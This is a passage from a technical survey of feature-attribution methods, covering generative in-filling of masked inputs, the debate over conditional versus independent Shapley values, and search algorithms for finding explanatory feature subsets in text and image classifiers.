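If BERT fills every gap at once, it samples each word independently of the other new words, so the result may be incoherent. Filling the gaps one at a time avoids this but takes one forward pass per gap.

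### Filling in images

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, did the same for images. They asked which region would change the classifier's output most if plausible alternatives replaced it. Their best filler was a generative adversarial network (a generator trained against a second network that tries to detect its output), which continues the surrounding texture into the gap. To find that region, they adjusted a mask over the image by gradient descent, generating new fillings at every step. This took about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

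Chang and colleagues compared fillers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs using two scores, with opposite results. The first score is better (lower) when the image can be cropped to a small highlighted region and the classifier still recognises it. Filling with a generative network scored −0.021, far better than the 0.836 for filling with the average colour. The second score checks whether the highlighted region matches a box that people drew around the object. The generative network did worse on this one, with an error of 57.0% against 53.1%. They argue that the boxes are a poor standard, since a classifier may need only part of the object, or may use its surroundings.

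Recent work has replaced these generators with diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the top-ranked patches, aiming for the class that the classifier rated second. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to turn a patient's scan into a healthy version, which serves as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Both methods steer the filling toward a chosen class instead of sampling neutrally, so the comparison addresses a specific question, such as "why diseased rather than healthy?", which is often what a doctor wants to know. But Integrated Gradients still evaluates the model on blends of the two scans, and these may be unrealistic even if both scans are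 realistic.

### When the filler puts the evidence back

A good filler may restore the evidence it is supposed to remove. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives an example with a photograph of three rose hips. The software that outlined the hips left a thin trace of them at the edge of the mask, and LaMa, a network for filling in images, used this trace to paint the hips back. Widening the mask by a few pixels hid the trace, so LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

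A wider mask doesn't help when the generator can infer the hidden content from legitimate context. If someone hides a goose's head but leaves the body, any competent generator will paint another goose's head. The classifier's confidence stays high and the head looks unimportant, even if the classifier depends on it. In the film review, the generator restored "loved" with probability 0.40 and chose "enjoyed", which is just as positive, with probability 0.50. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises generative fillers for constraining the replacement too strongly and instead proposes knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones but add no information about the label.

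In one test, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images and found that the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when a generative model filled the gaps than when blurs or flat colours did. They took this as a sign that the generatively filled images were closer to natural ones, which is probably right. But a generator that redraws the object would get the same result, which makes the test harder to interpret.

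### When little of the input is left

Generative models also need enough of the original input to fill the gaps plausibly. BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the tokens, and Kim and colleagues stopped their removal test at 20% because they expected BERT's replacements to get worse beyond that. The Stable Diffusion test removes between 10 and 50% of the image, because the model often adds a second object when more is missing. Sufficiency tests, however, keep as little as 5% of the tokens. A model given only "wonderful" and "loved" from the film review must invent the other eighteen words, and it could as easily write a wedding speech as a film review.

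The out-of-distribution problem then moves from the classifier to the model that fills in the missing features. A similar problem occurs with tables. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and traces a weakness to its pretraining data, which probably contained few tables with whole columns missing.

A model's training affects how it fills a gap, even when it has plenty of context. Kim and colleagues found that the words "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 in explanations of film reviews when ordinary BERT filled the gaps. After they fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier hadn't changed. For images, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that adding an inpainting network to LIME made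 explanations more robust on roughly the kinds of picture that the network fills well.

Repeating the analysis with a different filler is a useful check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) does this when comparing how people and vision-language models describe a scene after an object disappears. The main result held when a different type of generator removed the objects. The comparison also raises the concern that a generator may alter parts of the image outside the mask.

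Filling the gaps also adds computation. If LIME uses 1,000 altered copies of the twenty-word review, with about ten gaps in each, ten fillings per copy require 10,000 runs of the classifier. Filling the gaps one by one adds about 100,000 runs of the language model.

These weaknesses help interpret marginalization's poor result when Hase and colleagues compared Replace functions. Marginalization tries to compute $p(y \mid x_e)$, and no classifier that sees only $x_e$ can be more accurate than one that picks the most probable class under that distribution. A shortfall of more than ten points therefore suggests a bad approximation or an uneven comparison. The comparison was uneven, because marginalization was the only Replace function that did not use a vote over ten masks.

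The approximation was also rough. It used ten fillings per text from a pretrained BERT or RoBERTa, with up to 80% of the tokens missing. Oddly, ten fillings did slightly better than 25, 50 or 100 when Hase and colleagues tuned the number. Judging only from the notation, the formula in the supplement may explain this. It weights each filling by its probability, even though the fillings are already sampled from the language model, so probability counts twice. If the code did the same, the weights for a text with sixteen gaps would differ so much that one filling could outweigh all the others, and drawing more would hardly help. The experiment is evidence against a low-compute version of marginalization on heavily masked text, but it provides little evidence about how marginalization performs with one or two gaps.

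### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Even if the filler were perfect and needed no compute, there would still be a dispute about whether its fillings address the right question. The dispute has mostly been about Shapley values and the two definitions of $v(S)$ that Sarpong and Commey set out. The marginal definition, also called independent, interventional or off-manifold, ignores the present features when filling in the missing ones. The conditional definition, also called observational or on-manifold, fills in the missing features based on the present ones, as marginalization does. The "manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

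*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. The input is (1, 1).

| Features present | $v(S)$, independent | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
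| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is present. Independent replacement draws $x_1$ by a coin toss, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional replacement infers from $x_2 = 1$ that $x_1$ must be 1 as well. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which it can arrive gives, for independent replacement,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 + 0) = 0,$$

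and for conditional replacement

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 .$$

Conditional replacement gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake about causation to use conditional estimates. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so to find the effect of one input you set it and let the others vary as they normally do. Setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$ inside the program. They therefore think SHAP's common shortcut of replacing features independently is right, and that trying to improve it with better conditional estimates makes it worse.

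Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a conditional explanation may give credit to a sensitive feature the developer deliberately left out of the model, and so suggest that the model discriminates. They fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, yet all seven got nonzero conditional scores.

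They also found that conditional scores can be fragile when computed directly from the training data. The calculation averages the model's output over examples that match the input on the present features. If every value is unique, as often happens with precise measurements, the only match is the input itself. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over all possible orders gives every feature an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten scores identical. A generative model smooths over such gaps in the data, but the scores then depend on how it smooths them.

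### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, partly because independent replacement can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, presumably by inferring much the same information from other features, but its independent Shapley value for sex was zero. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

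Another experiment used artificial data in which the important features were known. Each point had twenty values, normally all near 0 or all near 1, and in an outlier the first five were near the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier correctly. Independent replacement failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most, because a copy with visible values near 0 often received replacements near 1, which turned it into an outlier. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

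People can also exploit the flaw. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who could manipulate a model's independent Shapley values by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. Their example of people who want to know what to change is loan applicants, whose risk of default they predicted with a linear model. They set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their mean values one at a time, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking. This result was guaranteed for a linear model, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The independent Shapley value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times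 its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to its mean.

Their other case is a biologist who uses the model only to find genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the independent one, because the fitted model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and conditional replacement spread the credit to the rest. Independent replacement also improved when they fitted a type of model that uses correlated genes together.

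### Which question did the reader ask?

Both sides are partly right, but the small example shows why no method can satisfy them both. Compare $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. The two models are identical on the inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any method that evaluates a model only on realistic inputs must therefore explain them identically, so it cannot assign zero importance to the unused feature in both. To learn which feature a model uses, we have to evaluate it on (0, 1) or (1, 0), where we should not trust a learned model's outputs to be sensible.

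Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which still sets the inputs but evaluates the model only on the data manifold. They report more accurate and intuitive explanations than earlier methods. This may well help when features are loosely correlated and many unusual combinations remain realistic, but it has the same limit when features always agree.

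The dispute also matters for social alignment. Suppose two training runs on these data produce $f$ and $g$. Independent replacement credits $x_1$ in one and $x_2$ in the other, a difference the data did not determine. By the argument of Hase and colleagues, readers don't expect that. But they probably don't expect an unused feature to get credit either. When people hear that $x_2$ mattered, many will assume that the model used it, and some will try to change it, as the interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest. Conditional replacement thus removes one source of misalignment but introduces another, unless the explanation makes clear that it measures what a feature reveals about the prediction.

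Training on incomplete inputs reduces the conflict by changing the model. A model that sometimes receives only $x_2$ during training has to learn to predict from it. The conditional attribution of 0.25 each then describes something the model can do, although the model may still rely on $x_1$ alone when both are present.

### How good does the filler have to be?

For anyone who wants conditional values, the main concern is the filler's accuracy. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, tested this on artificial recordings of movement, built so that the exact Shapley values are known under both the independent and conditional rules. They scored each method against the correct values for its own rule, because an independent method isn't meant to produce conditional values and shouldn't be marked wrong for differing from them. Generative fillers improved the explanations only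 when their conditional models were accurate. The choice of filler mattered less than whether the features were grouped by body joint, time window or both.

Unlike marginalization, their procedure averages several fillings into one and runs the classifier once. This takes less computation than averaging several predictions but can give a different result. For example, if half the plausible fillings show a walker with the left leg forward and half with the right, the average shows the legs together. That pose may not occur at that point in the stride, so the input can be unrealistic even though each filling is realistic.

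## Searching for the best subset of features

Training a model on incomplete inputs, or filling in removed features with a generative model, affects how the model handles part of an input, but an explanation method must still choose which features to keep. LIME, SHAP and occlusion choose them indirectly, by scoring each feature and keeping the highest-scoring ones. If people judge explanations by Sufficiency or Comprehensiveness, they could instead search directly for the subset of features with the best value on that metric.

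For an input with $d$ features and an explanation that keeps $k$ of them, the search problem for Sufficiency is

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e \in \{0,1\}^d,\; \sum_i e_i = k} \Big[f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{Replace}(x,e))_{\hat{y}}\Big].$$

Since $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the same for every $e$, this means finding the $k$ features that keep the model most confident in its original prediction. For Comprehensiveness, the search maximises the same expression to find the features whose removal lowers that confidence the most.

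A three-word review, "Fine, not bad", shows why scoring each word once may not be enough. These probabilities are invented:

| Words kept | P(positive) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| fine | 0.60 |
| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| fine, not | 0.35 |
| fine, bad | 0.30 |
| not, bad | 0.95 |
| all three | 0.90 |

The best single word is "fine", with a Sufficiency of 0.30. The best pair is "not" and "bad", with a Sufficiency of −0.05, and it doesn't contain "fine". No ranking of the three words can give the best explanation at both sizes, because the top two words always include the top one.

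### The number of subsets

There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to keep $k$ of $d$ features. Keeping 2 of 10 words gives 45 subsets, which a computer can check quickly. Keeping 10 of 100 gives about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. Hase and colleagues allowed each search 1,000 passes through the model, enough to examine about one in every 17 billion of these subsets. Their runtimes for the dataset with the longest texts imply about 28 passes per second. At that speed, examining all the subsets for one text would take almost 20,000 years.

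They could also have included explanations with fewer than $k$ words in the search. That larger space might contain a better explanation, but in a trial on SNLI they got better results with only explanations of exactly $k$ words, according to the supplement to their paper.

Search only selects among altered inputs, so it does not bring them into distribution. The Replace function determines what those inputs look like, and training determines how the model responds to them. On a Standard model, search can make the out-of-distribution problem worse, because the subset with the lowest Sufficiency may be the one on which the model behaves most erratically.

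Suppose 1,000 masked texts contain no useful evidence, so the correct probability for each is 0.50, but the model's log-odds for each are off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A text picked in advance has an average error of zero. The largest of the 1,000 errors is about 3.2 on average, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.96, and a search for the lowest Sufficiency would return that text. A longer search would find even larger errors.

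### Exhaustive search, random search and Anchors

Exhaustive search scores every subset, so it always finds the best one. With 1,000 passes, it can handle any sparsity for texts of up to 12 tokens, since 12 tokens have at most 924 subsets of any one size and 13 tokens have up to 1,716. Hase and colleagues ran it on the 500 shortest test sentences in SST-2 and used the results to measure how close the other methods came to the optimum.

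Random search draws subsets of size $k$ at random, scores each one and keeps the best. After 1,000 draws, the chance of having found a subset in the best 1% is above 99.99%, however many subsets there are, and the chance for the best 0.1% is 63%. Random search will almost never find the single best subset of a long text. Whether that matters depends on how much better the best subset is than the rest of the top 1%, so any more sophisticated search needs to be compared with random search.

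Anchors is a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, who also created LIME. It looks for a short rule, which is a set of words whose presence nearly always leads to the same prediction while the other words vary. It builds the rule word by word and tests the candidates on randomly altered copies of the text. This differs from minimising Sufficiency because an anchor has to preserve the predicted class across many partly altered copies, while Sufficiency depends on the model's confidence on a single copy that lacks all the other words.

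To make Anchors comparable with their own methods, Hase and colleagues limited it to 1,000 passes and capped the number of words in the rule. Anchors normally replaces missing words with a placeholder, but they blocked the model's attention to those positions instead, as they did for the other searches.

### Searches guided by gradients or by LIME

Gradients can indicate which words to try next, but an explanation consists of 0s and 1s, and a gradient needs values that can change gradually. Gradient Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, therefore gives each token a number $s_i$ that can take any value, and keeps token $i$ with probability $\sigma(s_i) = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$. At each step it does the following:

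1. Draw a mask from these probabilities. A technique known as Gumbel-Softmax makes the entries nearly 0 or 1 but leaves them adjustable, so that gradients can pass through them.
2. Run the model with this mask applied to its attention.
3. Compute a loss, which is higher when the model is less confident in its original prediction. Add a penalty if the expected number of kept tokens, $\sum_i \sigma(s_i)$, differs from a target of 5% of the text.
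4. Change every $s_i$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Every 20 steps, the search uses part of its budget to measure the actual Sufficiency or Comprehensiveness, so it can return the best state found. The final $s_i$ serve as importance scores. Hase and colleagues also tried training a single network to produce explanations for all texts at once. This approach did far worse in early experiments, perhaps because the mapping from texts to good explanations is hard to learn.

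Taylor Search keeps the explanation as a list of 0s and 1s and uses the gradient to choose a swap. Let $L(e) = -\ln f(\text{Replace}(x,e))_{\hat y}$ be the loss for the original prediction, and let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to $e_i$. If the search reveals a hidden token $i$ and hides a kept token $j$, then $e_i$ rises by 1 and $e_j$ falls by 1. To a first approximation the loss changes by

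$$\Delta L \approx g_i \cdot (+1) + g_j \cdot (-1) = g_i - g_j .$$

For Sufficiency the loss should fall, so the search picks the hidden token $i$ and kept token $j$ with the smallest $g_i - g_j$. For Comprehensiveness it picks the pair with the largest difference. The supplement reverses these rules, which would be correct if $i$ were the kept token and $j$ the hidden one. But its wording also allows the opposite reading, under which the search would choose the worst swap.

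Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 when "plot" is visible and "loved" is hidden. If $g$ is −0.8 for "loved" and 0.3 for "plot", swapping them should change the loss by −1.1, which would raise the probability to about 0.90. With 10 of 100 tokens kept, there are 900 possible swaps, and one backward pass estimates the effect of all of them. But the estimate extrapolates linearly from the current mask, and the network's response to revealing a whole word may be far from linear. Taylor Search allows for some bad estimates by using a beam search of up to 50 steps. The supplement gives the beam width as three in one place and five in another. Researchers had earlier used the same kind of approximation to find small edits that fool text classifiers.

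Ordered Search uses its first 250 passes to run LIME. LIME's linear model predicts that a subset's score is the sum of the weights of its words, so the search can rank subsets by predicted score without running the classifier. It uses the other 750 passes to check subsets in that order, starting with the highest. For example, if the weights are 0.30 for "wonderful", 0.28 for "loved", 0.10 for "acting" and 0.05 for "minute", it checks "wonderful, loved" first (0.58), then "wonderful, acting" (0.40), "loved, acting" (0.38) and "wonderful, minute" (0.35).

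The list is easy to produce because the model is linear. If the model included interactions between pairs of words, even finding the subset with the highest predicted score would become intractable. But Ordered Search depends on LIME's top few weights being roughly right. In a long text, nearly all of the first 750 subsets are variations on one selection that differ only in a few low-ranked words, so the search is unlikely to find a good subset that LIME rated poorly.

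### Parallel Local Search

Parallel Local Search (PLS) needs neither gradients nor LIME. It starts from random explanations and improves them by small steps, where a step exchanges one kept token for one hidden token. Hase and colleagues run ten such chains side by side, with 100 passes each. For Sufficiency, the procedure is:

```
seen = empty set
for each chain c = 1..10:
    e[c] = random unseen explanation that keeps k tokens
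    add e[c] to seen
compute Suff(e[1]), ..., Suff(e[10]) in one batch

repeat 99 times (or until every explanation is in seen):
    for each chain c = 1..10:
        p = e[c]
        repeat:
            in p, swap one random kept token with one random hidden token
        until p is not in seen
        add p to seen
        proposal[c] = p
    compute Suff of all ten proposals in one batch
    for each chain c = 1..10:
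        if Suff(proposal[c]) < Suff(e[c]):
            e[c] = proposal[c]

return the e[c] with the lowest Suff
```

For Comprehensiveness, the comparison is reversed.

This example follows one chain on the ten-word text "The acting is wonderful and I loved every single minute", with $k = 2$. The probabilities are again invented, and the probability of "positive" for the full text is 0.96. Each pair has 16 neighbours, because either of the two kept words can be swapped for any of the eight hidden ones.

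| Step | Swap | Proposed pair | P(positive) | Sufficiency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | is, minute | 0.58 | 0.38 | – |
| 1 | "is" for "loved" | loved, minute | 0.86 | 0.10 | Accept |
| 2 | "minute" for "and" | loved, and | 0.84 | 0.12 | Reject |
| 3 | "minute" for "wonderful" | loved, wonderful | 0.97 | −0.01 | Accept |

Because step 2 made things slightly worse, the chain stayed at "loved, minute" and made its next proposal from there.

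A chain that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a subset that is better than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Simulated annealing, an older, related algorithm, deals with this by also accepting worse subsets, often at first and then less and less. Hase and colleagues compared the two rules and got better results by accepting only improvements. With a budget this small, steps in the wrong direction may use up too much of it. The ten starting points also give some protection against getting stuck, and the computer can run ten texts in one batch much faster than one after another.

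The chains share one list of explanations already seen, which saves passes. A proposal may be several swaps away from the current explanation, because the random walk continues through subsets on the list until it reaches a new one. This sometimes lets a chain move on when all the neighbouring subsets are worse. The list also makes PLS an exhaustive search when the text is short enough. In the ten-word example, ten chains would have covered all 45 pairs after five batches.

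Neither effect helps much with long texts. An explanation that keeps 10 of 100 tokens has 900 neighbours, but a chain makes only 99 proposals in total, so it cannot check every neighbour of its starting point. There is usually a better subset one swap away from where the chain stops.

### How each method spends 1,000 passes

The budget covers both finding an explanation and scoring it, according to the supplement. Searches that compute the score at every step already have it when they finish, but LIME and Integrated Gradients must reserve four passes for scoring, one for each sparsity. The table shows the longest time each method took to explain 500 texts at one sparsity on a single RTX 2080 graphics processor.

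| Method | Use of the budget | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 996 passes to fit the weights, 4 to score | 2.5 |
| Ordered Search | 250 passes for LIME, 750 to check subsets | 3 |
| Random search | 1,000 subsets | 5 |
| PLS | 1,000 subsets | 5 |
| Taylor Search | Up to 1,000 passes | 5 |
| Gradient Search | Gradient steps, with a check every 20 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 498 forward and 498 backward passes, 4 to score | 11 |
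| Anchors | Up to 1,000 passes | 17 |

PLS therefore took up to 36 seconds per text. Anchors was slow enough that Hase and colleagues tested it on as few as three of their ten models for some datasets.

The comparison isn't entirely equal even with equal budgets, because a search method needs 4,000 passes to produce explanations at all four sparsities and LIME needs 1,000. LIME's weights provide all four explanations, but a search has to start again for each sparsity. Hase and colleagues defend the larger budget by arguing that a user may need only one sparsity, and they also report results with 250 passes per sparsity.

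### Ranking every word with beam search

Zhou and Shah search for one ranking of all the words instead of a separate subset for each sparsity. Their Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency scores cover explanations of every length, so a single ranking determines both, and they look for the ranking with the largest difference between the two. The sentences in their experiments average 19 words, and 19 words can be ranked in about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ ways.

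What makes this manageable is a property of the scores that they call additivity. A score $m$ is additive if

$$m(x,e) = \sum_{l=0}^{L} h(x, e^{(l)}),$$

where $L$ is the number of words and $e^{(l)}$ contains only the top $l$ words of the ranking. Each term depends on the words ranked so far and not on the order of the rest. An unfinished ranking therefore has a partial score that later choices cannot change, and the search can drop poor candidates early.

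The beam search starts with an empty ranking and tries extending it with each word. It keeps the $B$ extensions with the best partial scores, tries extending each with every remaining word, and repeats until all the words are ranked. With $B = 1$ this is greedy search, which adds the best next word at each step and never changes earlier choices.

The review "Fine, not bad" shows the difference, if we consider only Sufficiency and add up the probabilities as words appear. Greedy search starts with "fine" (0.60). Its best next step is "fine, not" (0.35), and with all three words (0.90) the total is 1.85. A beam of two also keeps "not" (0.40), which leads to "not, bad" (0.95) and a total of 2.25. This is the best possible ranking, but its one-word explanation is "not", although "fine" has a better Sufficiency. A search like PLS, which treats each sparsity separately, can choose "fine" for one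 word and "not, bad" for two. The advantage of a ranking is that its explanations of different lengths never contradict each other.

A beam of one examines 190 partial rankings for a 19-word sentence. Zhou and Shah report that a beam of one takes an average of 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.37 seconds for a beam of 100 and 4.75 seconds for LIME. Scores that aren't additive, such as a correlation between the ranking and the model's predictions, have no partial values to compare, so they suggest simulated annealing for those scores.

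The result is an order, which doesn't show how much more one word matters than the next or which words count against the prediction. Zhou and Shah add the signs afterwards by shifting the ranks so that as many words as possible have the same sign as their occlusion score. They delete words and run an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. They acknowledge that this may produce OOD inputs and leave the choice of a better method to other work, so their search has no protection against a model's erratic behaviour on fragments.

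### Selecting regions of an image

Most recent work on subset search concerns images. Researchers divide the image into perhaps 50 or 100 regions and then rank them. The regions are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines the best ranking as the one that maximises $\sum_r \mathcal{F}(S_r)$, where $S_r$ contains the top $r$ regions and $\mathcal{F}$ scores a set of regions. This is an additive score in Zhou and Shah's sense, so beam search would work too, but researchers mostly use greedy search because each evaluation requires running a large vision model.

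Ranking $N$ regions greedily takes $N(N+1)/2$ evaluations, or 1,225 for 49 regions. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 805 by filling the ranking from both ends. Each sweep over the remaining regions puts the best one in the highest open place and identifies the eight least promising. After a few more evaluations, one of those eight goes in the lowest open place.

LIMA scores a set of regions in four ways. Consistency is high if the visible regions give the network much the same internal representation as the target, and collaboration is high if removing them destroys that representation. A third score rewards confident predictions and a fourth rewards variety among the regions. The weights on these scores are 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01.

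There are good reasons to doubt Chen, Liang and colleagues' claim that the confidence score keeps the selected regions in-distribution. Feng and colleagues' models were highly confident about questions reduced to a single word, so high confidence does not indicate that an input resembles the training data. Rewarding confidence could even favour the masked images on which the network is most overconfident. The score also has very little influence, because it ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.05. A difference of 0.0025 in consistency offsets its entire range.

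*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) replaces the confidence score with a measure of how unusual the network's behaviour is. The method adds random noise to the network's weights several times and records how sensitive the output is to each layer. It then computes how far these sensitivities lie from those for the training data, and a greedy search favours regions where this distance is small.

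They use "out-of-distribution" to describe original photographs that differ from the training data, as when a classifier trained on one collection of bird pictures receives pictures from another, and not to describe the masked copies. But the greedy search computes the measure for sets of regions, so the measure might also steer the search away from masked copies that the network handles strangely, though their experiments don't test this.

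They compared their version with an earlier form of LIMA's search on the insertion score, where higher is better. The score rose from 0.725 to 0.737 on familiar birds, from 0.523 to 0.556 on birds from another collection, and from 0.311 to 0.349 on pictures of things other than animals. In object detection, insertion also improved, but deletion usually got worse. Deletion is the average confidence as the top regions disappear, so lower is better. On the familiar images of the COCO dataset, the deletion score rose from 0.073 to 0.126.

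Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.725 to 0.311 to the earlier method's failure on unfamiliar images. That may be part of the cause, but the insertion score averages the model's confidence, and a bird classifier is probably less confident about a picture of a bridge however good the explanation is. Comparisons between methods on the same images are more informative.

#### Whether greedy search comes with a guarantee

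Gupta and colleagues justify greedy search with a classical theorem. If adding a region never lowers the score (monotonicity), and a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it (submodularity), then greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible score. They state that their scores have both properties.

A network's confidence is often neither monotone nor submodular. In "Fine, not bad", adding "bad" to the empty set lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.40, while adding it to "not" raises it by 0.55. Gupta and colleagues also rescale their uncertainty measure within each batch of candidates. As written, this makes a set's score depend on the other candidates in the batch, and the theorem doesn't cover such scores.

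Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that submodularity fails for a whole family of scores, those that reward a set equally for being sufficient and for being necessary. Let $G(S)$ be the model's response when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and let $U$ be the set of all regions. The score is

$$F(S) = G(S) + G(U) - G(U \setminus S).$$

The scores of a set and its complement add up to a constant, $F(S) + F(U \setminus S) = 2G(U)$. So if two regions are partly redundant when added to some set $S$, they must reinforce each other by the same amount when added to the set of regions in neither $S$ nor the pair. Regions cannot reinforce each other under a submodular score, so they cannot be redundant either. The only submodular scores in this family are therefore those in which each region always contributes a fixed amount, and these require no search.

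The proof relies on equal weights, so it doesn't directly apply to LIMA's weights of 20 and 5. But Chen, Liang and colleagues don't claim submodularity. They present greedy search as a practical procedure and rely on experiments to show that it works.

PhaseWin is a faster version of greedy search. It scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, and sets aside those that added much less. For the next few choices, it rescores only a small window of promising regions, then does another full scan when their contributions drop. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, PhaseWin averaged 872 passes per image, compared with 1,736 for greedy search, and its insertion score was 0.799, compared with 0.824.

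Gu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square. They assume that regions form a fixed number of meaningful groups, that the first region from a group contributes most of the group's value, and that adding a region never hurts. LIMA's designers explicitly reject the last assumption because a distracting region can lower a model's confidence.

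#### Searching for a set of fixed size

In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to the problem Hase and colleagues posed for text, of finding the best set of exactly $k$ features. They point out that the top $k$ features in a greedy ranking may not be the best set, because some regions are useful only in combination.

The TRACE method starts with equal scores for all regions. It uses these scores to draw a batch of random masks with $k$ regions each, and runs the model on every mask. It then raises the scores of the regions that appear often in the best masks, draws a new batch, and repeats. Like Gradient Search, TRACE keeps one adjustable number per feature and samples masks from these numbers, but it needs no gradients and doesn't have to push masks towards the right size, because every mask already has $k$ regions.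 To get a full ranking, a user can continue with greedy search from the set that TRACE found.

They tested TRACE on vision-language models that wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether an object was in a picture. A single mask corrected 94.4% of these answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. This shows that the search is good at finding masks that change an answer. It is weaker evidence that the masks explain why the model was wrong, because the question allows only two answers and Zhang and McMillan found that optimised masks could make an image classifier predict almost any class they requested.

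Fixing $k$ in advance also sets the size of an explanation before we know how much evidence the model needs. *DD-CAM* (2026) determines the size during the search, using delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. It divides the units of the network's internal representation, rather than regions of the image, into groups. It then checks whether the prediction stays the same with only one group active, or with all the other groups active. If so, the search continues within that smaller set. It stops when the set is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit would change the prediction.

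A 1-minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest. In "Fine, not bad", the pair "not bad" is 1-minimal because neither "not" nor "bad" gives a positive prediction alone. But the single word "fine" also gives a positive prediction, with a probability of 0.60. Delta debugging returns whichever 1-minimal set it reaches first.

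## What the search experiments found, and the price of social alignment

Hase and colleagues compared their search algorithms with LIME, Integrated Gradients and Anchors on six text-classification datasets. SNLI and SST-2 have short inputs. In the other four, each input consists of a long document and a short query. The queries are yes/no questions in BoolQ, claims to check in FEVER, questions with proposed answers in MultiRC, and questions about the effect of a medical treatment in Evidence Inference. The explanation methods could hide words in the document but not in the query, because the query specifies what to look for.

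For each dataset, the team fine-tuned ten Standard BERT models and ten with Counterfactual Training, then explained predictions on 500 test inputs, using up to 1,000 passes per explanation. They hid words by blocking the model's attention to them, both in Counterfactual Training and in scoring. The table gives average scores in percentage points (lower Sufficiency and higher Comprehensiveness are better). In each cell, the first number is for Standard models and the second is for Counterfactual-Trained ones.

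| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | PLS | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.00 / 27.08 | −1.54 / 15.38 | −1.65 / 14.16 | 82.18 / 75.34 | 87.36 / 84.63 | 87.95 / 86.18 |
| SST-2 | 1.98 / 5.92 | −0.91 / 2.70 | −0.91 / 2.68 | 52.42 / 45.75 | 56.11 / 48.98 | 56.28 / 49.25 |
| BoolQ | 2.15 / −1.56 | −0.58 / −2.51 | −1.17 / −3.52 | 52.02 / 36.25 | 55.78 / 31.62 | 72.78 / 47.80 |
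| FEVER | −0.24 / 0.39 | −1.51 / −1.24 | −2.04 / −3.66 | 33.86 / 22.06 | 32.47 / 18.84 | 37.72 / 24.07 |
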